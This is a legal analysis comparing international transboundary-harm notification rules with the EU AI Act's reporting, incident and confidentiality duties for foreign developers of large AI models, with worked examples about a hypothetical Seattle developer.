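# Extraterritorial market-access rules as a substitute for international AI notification

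## What a notification treaty would give affected states

Prior notification is a duty in international law to tell other states about a hazardous activity that may harm them, before a government authorises it or an operator begins it. States have accepted such duties for shared rivers, industrial accidents and large industrial projects. Nobody seems to have identified an equivalent duty for artificial intelligence. A company can train a very capable model in one country and release it over the internet, and people elsewhere can then use it to attack banks or hospitals in countries whose governments had no advance notice.

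The European Union already receives some of the information that a notification treaty would provide. Its 2024 AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report to the European Commission, the EU's executive, if they offer those models in the EU. This is a market-access rule, meaning a condition that suppliers must meet to offer a product in a given market, wherever they are based. How well such a rule can substitute for a treaty depends on what a treaty would supply, a question international lawyers have studied for decades in relation to factories, dams and reactors.

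### The 2001 draft articles

The fullest general model is a set of 19 draft articles that the International Law Commission, the United Nations body responsible for codifying and developing international law, adopted in 2001. They apply to lawful activities that risk causing "significant" harm to persons, property or the environment in another state, even if the two states do not share a border. The risk can be either a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disastrous harm. *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) defines "significant" as more than detectable, but not necessarily serious or substantial.

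The articles set duties between a "state of origin", where the activity takes place, and a "state likely to be affected". For AI, the affected state is any state whose people or systems a model could harm, whether or not anyone sells the model there. The state of origin would usually be the developer's home state, meaning the state where the developer has its seat and which can control its exports. But if a Californian firm trained a model in a data centre in the Gulf, the duties would presumably fall first on the Gulf state, because the commentary gives priority to territorial jurisdiction when jurisdictions compete.

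The procedure starts with a licence. Article 6 of the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* obliges the state of origin to require its prior authorisation for any activity within the articles' scope, any major change to one, and any plan that would turn a harmless activity into a hazardous one. Activities already under way need authorisation too. Much of the later procedure depends on this requirement, because a government that does not license the training or release of AI models has no decision to delay while its neighbours reply.

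The government must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. The operator normally carries out the assessment under official guidelines. The Commission presumed that the state would then name an authority to evaluate the assessment and would accept responsibility for its conclusions. Domestic law largely determines what the assessment must cover.

If the assessment indicates a risk of significant harm in another state, Article 8 requires "timely notification". The state of origin must share the assessment and the available technical information behind it, even if the operator is a private company. According to the International Law Commission, that information includes the analysis as well as the raw data, and any data that become available later. The state of origin must then wait up to six months for the affected state's response before it decides on authorisation.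 That would be a long wait for an AI developer, and a treaty on models might well set a shorter one, but the principle is that the affected state gets time to study the evidence while its response can still influence the decision.

Either state can ask for consultations, which both must conduct in good faith. They look for measures that strike an "equitable balance of interests", and Article 10 lists factors to weigh, including the degree of risk, the value of the activity to the state of origin and the cost of prevention. The affected state cannot veto the activity. If the talks fail, the state of origin may go ahead, but it must take the affected state's interests into account.

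An affected state that has not been notified can also start the process itself. Under Article 11, it may ask the state of origin to reassess the activity if it has reasonable grounds and documents them. If the state of origin refuses, it must give documented reasons, and the affected state can insist on consultations if those reasons do not satisfy it. During the consultations, the state of origin must on request introduce feasible measures to reduce the risk and, "where appropriate", suspend the activity for a reasonable period. This is the closest the text comes to letting an affected state halt an activity. But under the commentary a vague apprehension is not enough, and a government that knows nothing about an unreleased model would struggle to document any grounds.

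The duties continue after authorisation. The states exchange relevant information while the activity runs and sometimes afterwards. Each state must inform the people likely to be affected and find out their views. The state of origin prepares contingency plans and, in an emergency, must notify affected states without delay and by the fastest means it has.

Article 14 contains the exception most likely to cause trouble for AI. It lets the state of origin withhold information that is vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property. The International Law Commission meant this exception to be narrow, and a state that invokes it must still supply as much information as it can, such as a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the possible harm. But the useful technical details of a frontier model (one of the most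 capable of its time) could easily be both trade secrets and security matters. An affected state might learn that a model is dangerous to computer networks in general but not which weaknesses it can exploit.

### What legal force the articles have

The draft articles are not a treaty. The General Assembly has returned to them every few years without deciding what to do with them. In November 2022, according to the UN General Assembly's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022), the Assembly's legal committee, the Sixth Committee, recommended a resolution that again commended the articles to governments, invited comments on a possible convention and put the item on the agenda of the 82nd session in 2027. In that autumn's debate, as the United Nations recorded, the representative of Antigua and Barbuda, speaking for small island states, said that states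 had yet to decide whether to draw up a convention.

Parts of the content may bind states anyway as customary law, which comes from what states generally do and accept as law. Sreenivasa Rao Pemmaraju, the Commission's special rapporteur on the topic, argues in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that court decisions have confirmed the main components, including the duties to inform and consult. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, was more cautious in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It said that diligence in preventing significant harm to the environment "sometimes" implies a duty to notify and consult, namely when an activity creates a risk of significant harm and notification and consultation are necessary to determine how to prevent it. The Court addressed only environmental harm, so a government that wanted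 to use the rule against the home state of an AI developer would have to persuade a court to extend it.

A state may face little consequence even for a clear breach. Pemmaraju describes the Pulp Mills case of 2010, in which Uruguay had authorised mills on a river it shares with Argentina. A treaty between the two required Uruguay to inform and engage Argentina first, and it had not done so. The Court found that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties, but found no breach of its substantive ones. It held that declaring the procedural breach was a sufficient remedy, so Uruguay could keep the mill.

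The duty to notify is also limited because it depends on an assessment that the state of origin controls. In a 2015 judgment, the Court held that Nicaragua did not have to notify Costa Rica about dredging in a border river because the dredging carried no risk of significant harm across the border. A neighbouring state can use its own engineers to dispute such a finding about a river, but the developer and perhaps its government hold nearly all the evidence about an unreleased AI model.

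### The difficulty of "physical consequences"

Article 1 limits the International Law Commission's draft articles to harm that arises through the "physical consequences" of an activity. The Commission wanted only to exclude harm from monetary or socio-economic policy, and it thought a physical test was the most effective way to do so. But it read the phrase strictly, requiring that the activity itself have a physical quality and that the harm flow from that quality. In its example of a weapons stockpile, the risk of an explosion counts, but the risk of war does not, because storing weapons does not entail using them in a war.

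AI models are hard to classify here. Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into the controls of a water plant in another country and people fall ill. Illness is physical enough, but the harm depends on software and on the criminal's own decision, so it somewhat resembles the wartime use of stockpiled weapons. A model that attacked the plant without anyone's instruction would be closer to the exploding depot, although the home state's lawyers could still argue that code has no explosive or toxic properties. The case for coverage would be weaker still if the attack only emptied bank accounts.

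Pemmaraju is open to some extension. He draws on the legal scholar Akiko Takano, who considers environmental harm and cyberattacks similar enough to apply duties of diligence and cooperation to both. He also accepts that some risks without physical consequences, where nobody can trace a source or causal link, need to be treated on a different basis. Relying on interpretation to bring AI under the 2001 text would be unwise. A treaty on AI notification would need its own scope clause and would have to settle whether it covers misuse by third parties.

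### Notice after the event: the 1986 nuclear convention

States have been readier to promise warnings about accidents. They adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident about five months after the Chernobyl reactor disaster of April 1986, and it entered into force on 27 October that year. Unlike the draft articles, it binds the states that have joined it. According to a summary by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Convention applies when an accident has led or may lead to a release across a border that could matter for radiological safety in another state. States must report such accidents if they involve the facilities and activities on the Convention's list, and may report other nuclear accidents. They notify the affected states, directly or through the IAEA, as well as the IAEA itself.

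The required content, as reproduced by the International Law Commission, includes the time, place and nature of the accident, its assumed cause and likely development, the character of the release, current and forecast weather, monitoring results, the protective measures taken off site, and the predicted behaviour of the release over time. A neighbouring government can use this information to keep people indoors or test milk while the cloud is still on its way.

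The Convention gives the neighbour no say over whether the reactor runs. It would be the easier model for AI diplomacy, since governments would not have to license anything or wait for anyone. But notice could come too late. Stolen credentials or a copied model can be in use abroad before the home state has drafted its notification, whereas a radioactive cloud takes hours or days to arrive and follows a roughly predictable path.

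### Whether an AI notification treaty exists

By late November 2026, no binding treaty of either kind was known for AI, though a broader treaty, such as the Council of Europe's convention on AI, could contain a clause on exchanging information. Governments had instead publicly issued a series of political statements. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body.

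In November a France-led group went somewhat further on information. Its declaration, published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), accepts that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. According to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the signatories promised more information sharing, "early warning systems" for serious cyber incidents and failures of control over AI, and a public repository of non-sensitive information about risk assessments. Japan, Norway, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among those that endorsed it. The promises resemble the 1986 Convention more than Article 8, but unlike the Convention, they are not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content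 but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Later that month Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that the EU was considering a global deal after the US midterm elections, which suggests that EU officials did not think they already had one.

### How a market-access rule works

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and each of them then has to pass laws or take other steps to make its companies comply. A market-access rule skips both stages. The jurisdiction that sets the rule, called the regulating market, makes its demand a condition of offering a product to customers on its own territory. A toy maker in Vietnam that wants to sell in France has to meet EU safety rules for toys, and Vietnam's government plays no part. The firm complies because it wants the sales. If it refused, the regulator could keep the product out or fine the firm,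 depending on what the law allows.

Because a market-access rule applies to developers that enter the market, it can reach one whose home state would never sign a notification treaty. But a developer that stays out of the market may have no obligations to the regulator, however dangerous its model. The information goes to the authority named in the law, which has no general reason to pass it on. The home state has made no commitments, so it remains free to restrict what its companies export or disclose.

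A market-access rule can also change the product, which notice alone cannot do. For example, a developer might discover that its model can find flaws in the software that runs power grids. If it tells the government of Kenya, the country's grid remains just as exposed until someone repairs the software. If the developer instead blocks such requests for every user in the world and tells no government, Kenyans have a safeguard but their government has no information. Firms sometimes apply EU rules worldwide, and other legislatures sometimes copy them, a pattern that scholars call the Brussels effect. A safeguard can spread this way without any report reaching another state.

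### Six questions for comparing the cases

The table compares the two international models and the general form of a market-access rule on six questions.

| Question | 2001 draft articles | 1986 nuclear convention | Market-access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report? | The state of origin | The state responsible for the facility or activity | The supplier |
| When? | Before authorisation, and at once in an emergency | After an accident that may affect another state | Whenever the rule requires, often before or at the time of sale |
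| What? | The risk assessment and the technical information behind it, minus secrets | The facts of the accident and a forecast of the release | Whatever the regulating market demands |
| To whom? | States likely to be affected | Affected states and the IAEA | The regulator of that market |
| Can the recipient object or be consulted? | Consultation, but no veto | No say over the activity itself | The regulator may be able to refuse or restrict sale; other states have no role |
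| What protection can follow? | Agreed precautions, sometimes a temporary suspension | Emergency measures by the affected state | Safeguards in the product sold there, and elsewhere only if the supplier extends them |

Of the three, the market-access rule can give a state the strongest power to object. An affected state under the 2001 articles can delay an activity and argue about it, while a regulator with the right powers can ban a product, though only from its own market. An attacker in one country can still use a model against a second country where it has never been on sale.

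## How the EU AI Act makes foreign developers report to Brussels

Suppose a company in Seattle, with all its staff, computers and bank accounts in the United States, plans to train a large AI model and sell it worldwide, including in Europe. It will still have to notify the European Commission about the model under the AI Act, keep technical documentation ready for officials and report serious incidents.

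The Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly without member states having to pass their own versions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, amended the Act, but most of the changes concern other matters. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that the package delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows almost no change to the duties that concern the Seattle company. Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since 2 August 2026. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

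### Which developers the Act covers

Article 2 covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether the provider is established in the EU or elsewhere. A provider is a body that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether customers pay for it or get it free.

A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other firms can build it into their own products. That definition leaves borderline cases unclear, so the Commission published guidelines in July 2025 with a numerical test. According to Society for Computers & Law's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), the test is whether training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and whether the model can generate language, or images or video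 from text. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describes them as the interpretation that will guide enforcement, so a company that ignored them would be taking a risk.

Under Article 2, the Act applies to a foreign provider of a finished AI system, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications, if people use the system's output in the EU. It has no equivalent rule for the models inside those systems. If a consultancy in Chicago used an American model to write a report for a client in Munich, the consultancy might come under some of the Act's rules for systems, but the model's developer would not have any duties to the Commission merely because the report went to Germany. The developer's duties depend on whether it places the model on the EU market.

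### What counts as placing a model on the market

Article 3 defines "placing on the market" as first making a model available in the EU, and "making available" as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. Under the 2025 guidelines, the method of supply hardly matters. The Seattle company would place its model on the market by offering it to European customers through a programming interface or cloud service, putting it in a phone app or chatbot website, or copying it onto a customer's own machines.

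A company that sells its model only outside the EU can still have duties under the Act if another firm brings the model in. Suppose a Brazilian firm licenses the Seattle company's model, builds a legal assistant on it and sells the assistant in Portugal. Under the guidelines, the Seattle company normally counts as the model's provider, even though it never dealt with a European customer. It can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding distribution and use in the EU, including use inside other firms' products. If the Brazilian firm then sells in Portugal anyway, it becomes the provider of the model itself and takes on the duties.

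The Brazilian firm probably does not know how much computing power the training took or what the safety tests found, and it cannot change how the developer trained the model. The Commission could fine the firm for lacking proper documentation, but would still not have the information. A developer that gives up European sales can therefore use the exclusion to lawfully keep a model's details from Brussels.

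It is harder still to tell whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception. In *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, interprets the two provisions together as excluding such models from the Act altogether. But internal use can go beyond research. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules also cover models used in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A likely example is a model that a bank uses internally to decide which Europeans get a mortgage.

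Recital 97, in the Act's introductory text, seems to go further for the most dangerous models. It exempts models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a service and do not affect anyone's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Read literally, that could cover a very capable model that the Seattle company uses only to help its own engineers. A regulator might try that reading, but I would not count on it in court. A recital helps judges interpret an article but cannot create a duty by itself, and the articles impose the duties on providers, who by definition place something on the market.

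Under the guidelines, a developer places a model on the market by putting its weights in a public repository from which Europeans can download them. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's help. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, but under Articles 53 and 54 the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

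### The compute threshold

The Act's heavier duties apply only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Its examples include making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and losing control of an autonomous model.

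Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Such capabilities are difficult to measure before a model exists, so the article presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 experts, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

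A large developer can pass the threshold in days. Suppose the Seattle company has 100,000 chips, each performing 4×10^14 useful operations a second. Together they perform 4×10^19 operations a second and reach the threshold of 10^25 operations in 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days. A training run of 5×10^26 operations, 50 times the threshold, would take the same chips about 145 days.

| Operations completed | Time since training began | Effect under the Act |
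|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | About 42 minutes | Passes the guidelines' mark for a general-purpose model |
| 10^25 | About 2.9 days | Article 51 presumes high-impact capabilities |
| 5×10^26 | About 145 days | None; the planned run ends |

With ten times as many chips, the company would pass the threshold in about seven hours. At that scale, a developer's model enters the regulated class almost as soon as training starts, when it can do very little and nobody has tested it for dangerous capabilities.

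### When notice falls due

Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest within two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". If the company starts training on 1 March 2027, it passes 10^25 operations late on 3 March. Counting from then, it must notify the Commission by 17 March, more than four months before the run finishes in late July.

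The second half of the phrase can bring the date forward. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of the relevant introductory text, explains that developers allocate computing power in advance and can therefore know whether a model will meet the threshold "before the training is completed". The recital does not require notice before training begins, but its reasoning supports it. On that reading, if the Seattle company's board approves the run on 4 January and the company reserves 100,000 chips for five months that day, it already knows that its model will meet the threshold. It would have to notify the Commission by 18 January, six weeks before training starts.

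The company could dispute this reading by arguing that in January it is not yet a provider and has nothing to notify. It is still doing research and development, which Article 2(8) leaves outside the Act, and it may not have decided whether to sell in Europe. A company that has announced a European launch would find it hard to argue this, because the recital describes the notice as a way for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, "to anticipate the placing on the market". A genuinely undecided company has a better case, and one that never intends to sell in the EU seems to owe no notice. The early date therefore works best for developers already committed to the European market, which include several of the largest.

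The notice may not contain much. Article 52 requires the information necessary to show that the model meets the condition, which for the compute test could be little more than a calculation like the one above. The provider does not have to say what the model might do to a power grid, and in January 2027 the company could not have answered that. The provider may also argue that its model, despite its size, exceptionally presents no systemic risk. If the Commission is not convinced, the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

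### Why notice is not a request for permission

Article 52 requires no licence, approval or standstill period, so the Seattle company can send its notice and continue training without waiting for a reply. The 2001 draft articles, by contrast, would delay authorisation while affected states responded. The AI Act gives the Commission earlier knowledge than many treaties would, but no corresponding power to make the developer pause.

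Early notice is still useful because it lets the AI Office start talking with the company, line up testers and read the safety plans before release. Recital 112 singles out models that developers plan to release as open source, because the Act's requirements may be harder to enforce once the weights are public. A company can't withdraw weights that others have downloaded the way it can switch off a cloud service.

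Article 52(6) also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. By late November 2026, more than a year after developers' duty to notify began, no such list seemed to be public. The article sets no deadline for publishing it. But the list is the only part of this procedure that the Act requires to be public, and a government in Nairobi or Jakarta could learn from even a bare list of names which models the EU puts in its most serious class.

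### The technical file and the European representative

Article 54 requires the Seattle company to appoint, by written mandate, an authorised representative in the EU before it sells there. The representative checks that the company has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other obligations, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model enters the market, and answers the AI Office's reasoned requests. This gives officials a contact who is within reach of European law. If the representative has reason to think that the company is breaking its obligations, the representative must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why, which may provide evidence against the company.

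Article 53 requires the company to document how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and to keep that documentation current. The company must also give firms that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training material.

Only the last of these is public. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the technical file stays with the company and its representative until the AI Office or a national authority asks for it. The Act's confidentiality rules then cover the file, including any trade secrets. The Commission therefore learns automatically that a large model is coming, but under the Act alone it has to ask for the evidence needed to judge the danger.

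### Safety duties and incident reports

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and the hardware it runs on from intruders, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

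The duty to reduce risks applies to risks "at Union level", and Article 3 ties systemic risk to a significant impact on the EU market. The Seattle company therefore does not have to assess separately what harm its model could do in Kenya. Often this would make little difference, since a model that can break into European hospitals can probably break into Kenyan ones. It would matter when the danger is local, such as an attack on a payment system that only East Africans use.

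The definition of a serious incident is less confined to Europe, because only the part about fundamental rights refers to EU law. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, to a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or to serious harm to property or the environment. A provider could therefore have to report a death in Nairobi to Brussels, although Article 55 doesn't require it to tell the Kenyan authorities.

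The definition also requires that harm has already happened. If an engineer stopped a model just before it shut down a power station, the company might have nothing to report under Article 55.

### What the Code of Practice adds

"Without undue delay" is open to interpretation, and Article 55 does not set out what a risk assessment has to look like. The voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides much of the detail. Providers can rely on it to show compliance, and according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, the Commission has confirmed that it is adequate for that purpose.

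The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are open to all providers of general-purpose models, and the chapter on safety and security only to the few whose models present systemic risk. The safety chapter matters most for reporting, because its signatories send the AI Office documents that the Act alone would let them keep until asked.

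The first is a safety and security framework, a standing policy in which the company explains how it will identify systemic risks, what level of risk it will accept and which safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. A signatory must finalize the framework within four weeks of its Article 52 notice and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must then send the AI Office a copy within five business days. If the Seattle company gave notice on 18 January 2027, its framework would be due by 15 February, two weeks before training began.

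The model report comes later and covers the particular model. In it, the company describes the model's capabilities, the results of the risk assessment and tests, and the safeguards, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office should have the report by the time the company places the model on the market, but a provider acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it supplies an interim report. If the Seattle company released its model on Friday 1 October 2027, the full report could arrive as late as 22 October.

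So the report, the document most useful to a worried government, can reach the AI Office on launch day or three weeks afterwards. The Office may know about a model for nine months and still have little time to study the final evidence before the model is released to the public. Officials can ask for drafts and test results earlier, and a sensible company would probably share some, but the Code does not give them a fixed review period between the report and the release.

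The Code is firmer about accidents. The time for a first report runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved, and depends on what happened:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying itself out of the company's control;
- ten days for a death;
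- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The company must report once it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. It updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Listing cybersecurity breaches separately improves on the Act, because an intruder could steal a model's weights before causing any death or damage.

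Arab48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories on the Commission's list. When the Commission opened the list in 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Code's safety and security chapter, while the others signed the whole Code. Meta publicly refused to sign that summer. Under the Act, a company that refuses must still notify the Commission of its models and report incidents, and the Commission expects it to report how it intends to comply. Non-signatories are not bound by the Code's timetable, so the AI Office has to argue with each of them about what "undue delay" means.

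### Requests, evaluations and fines

Suppose the AI Office thinks the Seattle company's model report lacks detail. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the company's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The demand must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The AI Office may hold informal talks first. The Commission sent its first such demands on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

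If the answers are not good enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board. The office can also test models to investigate systemic risks at Union level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts and ask for access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. This goes beyond anything in the 2001 draft articles. How well the AI Office can use the power will depend on its staff. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report, said that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies from Europe, America and China. It also mentioned a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could be as valuable as formal testing, since employees may know what a company has left out.

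If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce the risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These Article 93 powers are the closest the Act comes to a veto. They mostly apply to models already on the market, so the January notice is still not an application for approval.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, fails to answer a request properly, refuses access to a model or ignores a measure under Article 93. The 3% limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million. If the Seattle company took in €20 billion a year, its maximum fine would be €600 million, even if only a small part of that income came from Europe. The company could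 respond to the Commission's preliminary findings and ask the EU's Court of Justice to reduce or cancel the fine.

A developer that misses a notice can also be fined, since Article 101 covers any infringement of the relevant provisions. But collecting €600 million from a company whose money is all in the United States could take years, especially if the American government objected, so the more immediate threat to the developer is losing European customers.

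## What the Act lets other states learn

Most of what the Seattle company reports under the AI Act stays with EU regulators. The government of Kenya has no right to see the early notice, the model report or even the report of an incident in Nairobi. It can read what the Act makes public, hope that someone in Europe warns it, and try to negotiate access to the rest. Even with full access, it would learn only about the risks the company chose to study, and the company may not have studied risks in Kenya.

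### Whether providers must assess harm outside the EU

The scope of a provider's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks depends on the phrase "at Union level" in Article 55(1)(b) and on the definition of systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, ties systemic risk to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and to "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain (the firms that build on a model and sell the results).

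The company's lawyers could argue that harm in Kenya falls outside this duty unless it also reaches Europe, and several other parts of the law would support them. Article 1 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives its purpose as protection against "the harmful effects of AI systems in the Union". Article 2 covers affected persons only if they are located in the Union. Article 56 repeats "at Union level" when it describes the risks that codes of practice should cover. The EU also adopted the Act mainly under its power to regulate its internal market.

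The definition leaves some room for a wider reading. Its list of harms has no location attached, and the "their" in "their reach" can't refer to "a risk", which is singular. The words about the Union market might therefore describe the models, in which case a model would need to matter to the European market but could cause harm anywhere. This reading is strained, and Article 55 would bring "at Union level" back in anyway.

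A better argument is that catastrophes can spread across borders. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025), a legal article from Stockholm University, lists ripple effects beyond the source among the four main characteristics of systemic risk. One of its examples is air travel, which helps people respond to disasters but also helped spread COVID-19. A virus designed with an AI model and released in Nairobi could reach Frankfurt by the next morning, so a company that honestly assessed the risk to Europe would have to include that release.

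Both readings therefore cover a pandemic, and probably also an attack that closed the port of Singapore for a month, since European factories would soon run short of parts. Severe harm that stays local is harder to classify. Suppose a model helps someone open the gates of a dam in Laos, and several thousand people drown. It is hard to see a significant impact on the EU market, so the narrow reading seems right in this case, and the company would have no duty under Article 55 to consider Laos in particular.

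Much of the evidence would still exist, because signatories to the Code of Practice assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But a company might check that its model refuses dangerous requests in the EU's 24 official languages without testing it in Lao or Swahili. It could also ignore Laotian deaths when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, whereas the 2001 draft articles make the risk to the affected state one of the factors to weigh.

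The company makes these choices first, and the AI Office can then object. Carey argues that the Act leaves the definition of systemic risk open-ended and delegates much of its content to providers. Carey is writing about legal certainty in Europe, but this delegation also means that a firm in Seattle largely decides whether anyone studies the dams in Laos.

The Act also relies on other European laws to deal with some misuse of AI. *Risk without borders*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, checked the Act against nine kinds of malicious use. Only state surveillance and oppression had extensive coverage, and four kinds had no direct coverage, including biological and chemical weapons. Legislators left some of these gaps on purpose because other laws already made the conduct a crime. That makes sense within the EU, but the Institute warns that comparable rules may not exist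 elsewhere. The paper slightly understates the Act's coverage of biological weapons, since the general duties on systemic risk require providers to look for such dangers. It is right about military AI, because Article 2 excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government worried about a European army's AI would therefore learn nothing from the Act.

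### Selling abroad what the EU bans

The Act prohibits social scoring outright, where someone rates people on their behaviour or character and they then suffer unjustified or unrelated disadvantages. Suppose a company in Lyon builds a social-scoring system and sells it to a government in Central Asia, which runs it on its own computers. The Act covers deployers, meaning those who use a system under their own authority, if they are in the Union. It also covers providers that place systems on the Union market or put them into service there. The Lyon company does neither, and its customer is in Central Asia, so the Act does not stop the sale unless someone uses the system's output in the Union.

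The answer could change if the Lyon company ran the system from France on its customer's behalf, because it might then be a deployer itself and the ban on use would apply. A well-advised company would hand over the software and leave the customer to run it. The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use exports might still require a licence, but its rules on surveillance technology target tools for covert monitoring and would not obviously cover a scoring program.

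The European Parliament tried to close this gap in its June 2023 version of the Act, which would have extended the bans to EU-based providers that supplied prohibited systems outside the Union. Parliament argued that such practices are just as unacceptable there. The final Act left this out. Amnesty International called the omission a double standard, because European companies could profit from technology that EU law treats as an unacceptable danger to human rights.

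The omission most likely stems from the Act's legal basis. The EU wrote the Act to make its internal market work, and a sale in Tashkent has little effect on that market. Defenders could add that the buyer's country is free to ban the system, but this does little to protect its citizens when their government is the buyer.

Legislators kept to the same boundary in 2026, when they banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, with effect from 2 December. For providers, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) limits the ban to placing such systems on the market or putting them into service. It adds that the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical capability to generate or alter images. This protects makers of ordinary image software, but it also means the Act does not prevent a European firm from building a prohibited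 product for sale elsewhere.

If a national authority finds that an AI system is dangerous, Articles 79 and 82 require the operator to correct every copy it has made available on the Union market. They do not mention copies outside the Union, such as those in Nairobi.

### What Article 78 keeps confidential

Articles 53 and 55 apply the confidentiality rules of Article 78 to information that officials obtain from model providers. Those rules require the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and source code, inspections and investigations, legal proceedings, classified information, and public and national security. According to *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal*, a notice from the German occupational-safety body KAN, Article 78 began to apply together with the chapter on general-purpose models, so officials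 have had to follow these rules since the first notices were due.

The general duty of confidentiality makes no exception for foreign governments. Unless another provision allows disclosure, an official in Brussels must withhold protected information from a ministry in Nairobi much as they would from a newspaper. But the duty protects particular interests, and some of what Kenya would want to know may not affect any of them. For example, the fact that a new model is good at attacking hospital equipment is hardly a trade secret.

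Article 78(2) lets authorities request only data that are strictly necessary for assessing risk and using their powers, and requires them to delete the data once they no longer need them. The AI Office would therefore struggle to justify an extra test in Swahili for Kenya's benefit. If Kenyan investigators asked for evidence two years after an attack, the Office might already have deleted it.

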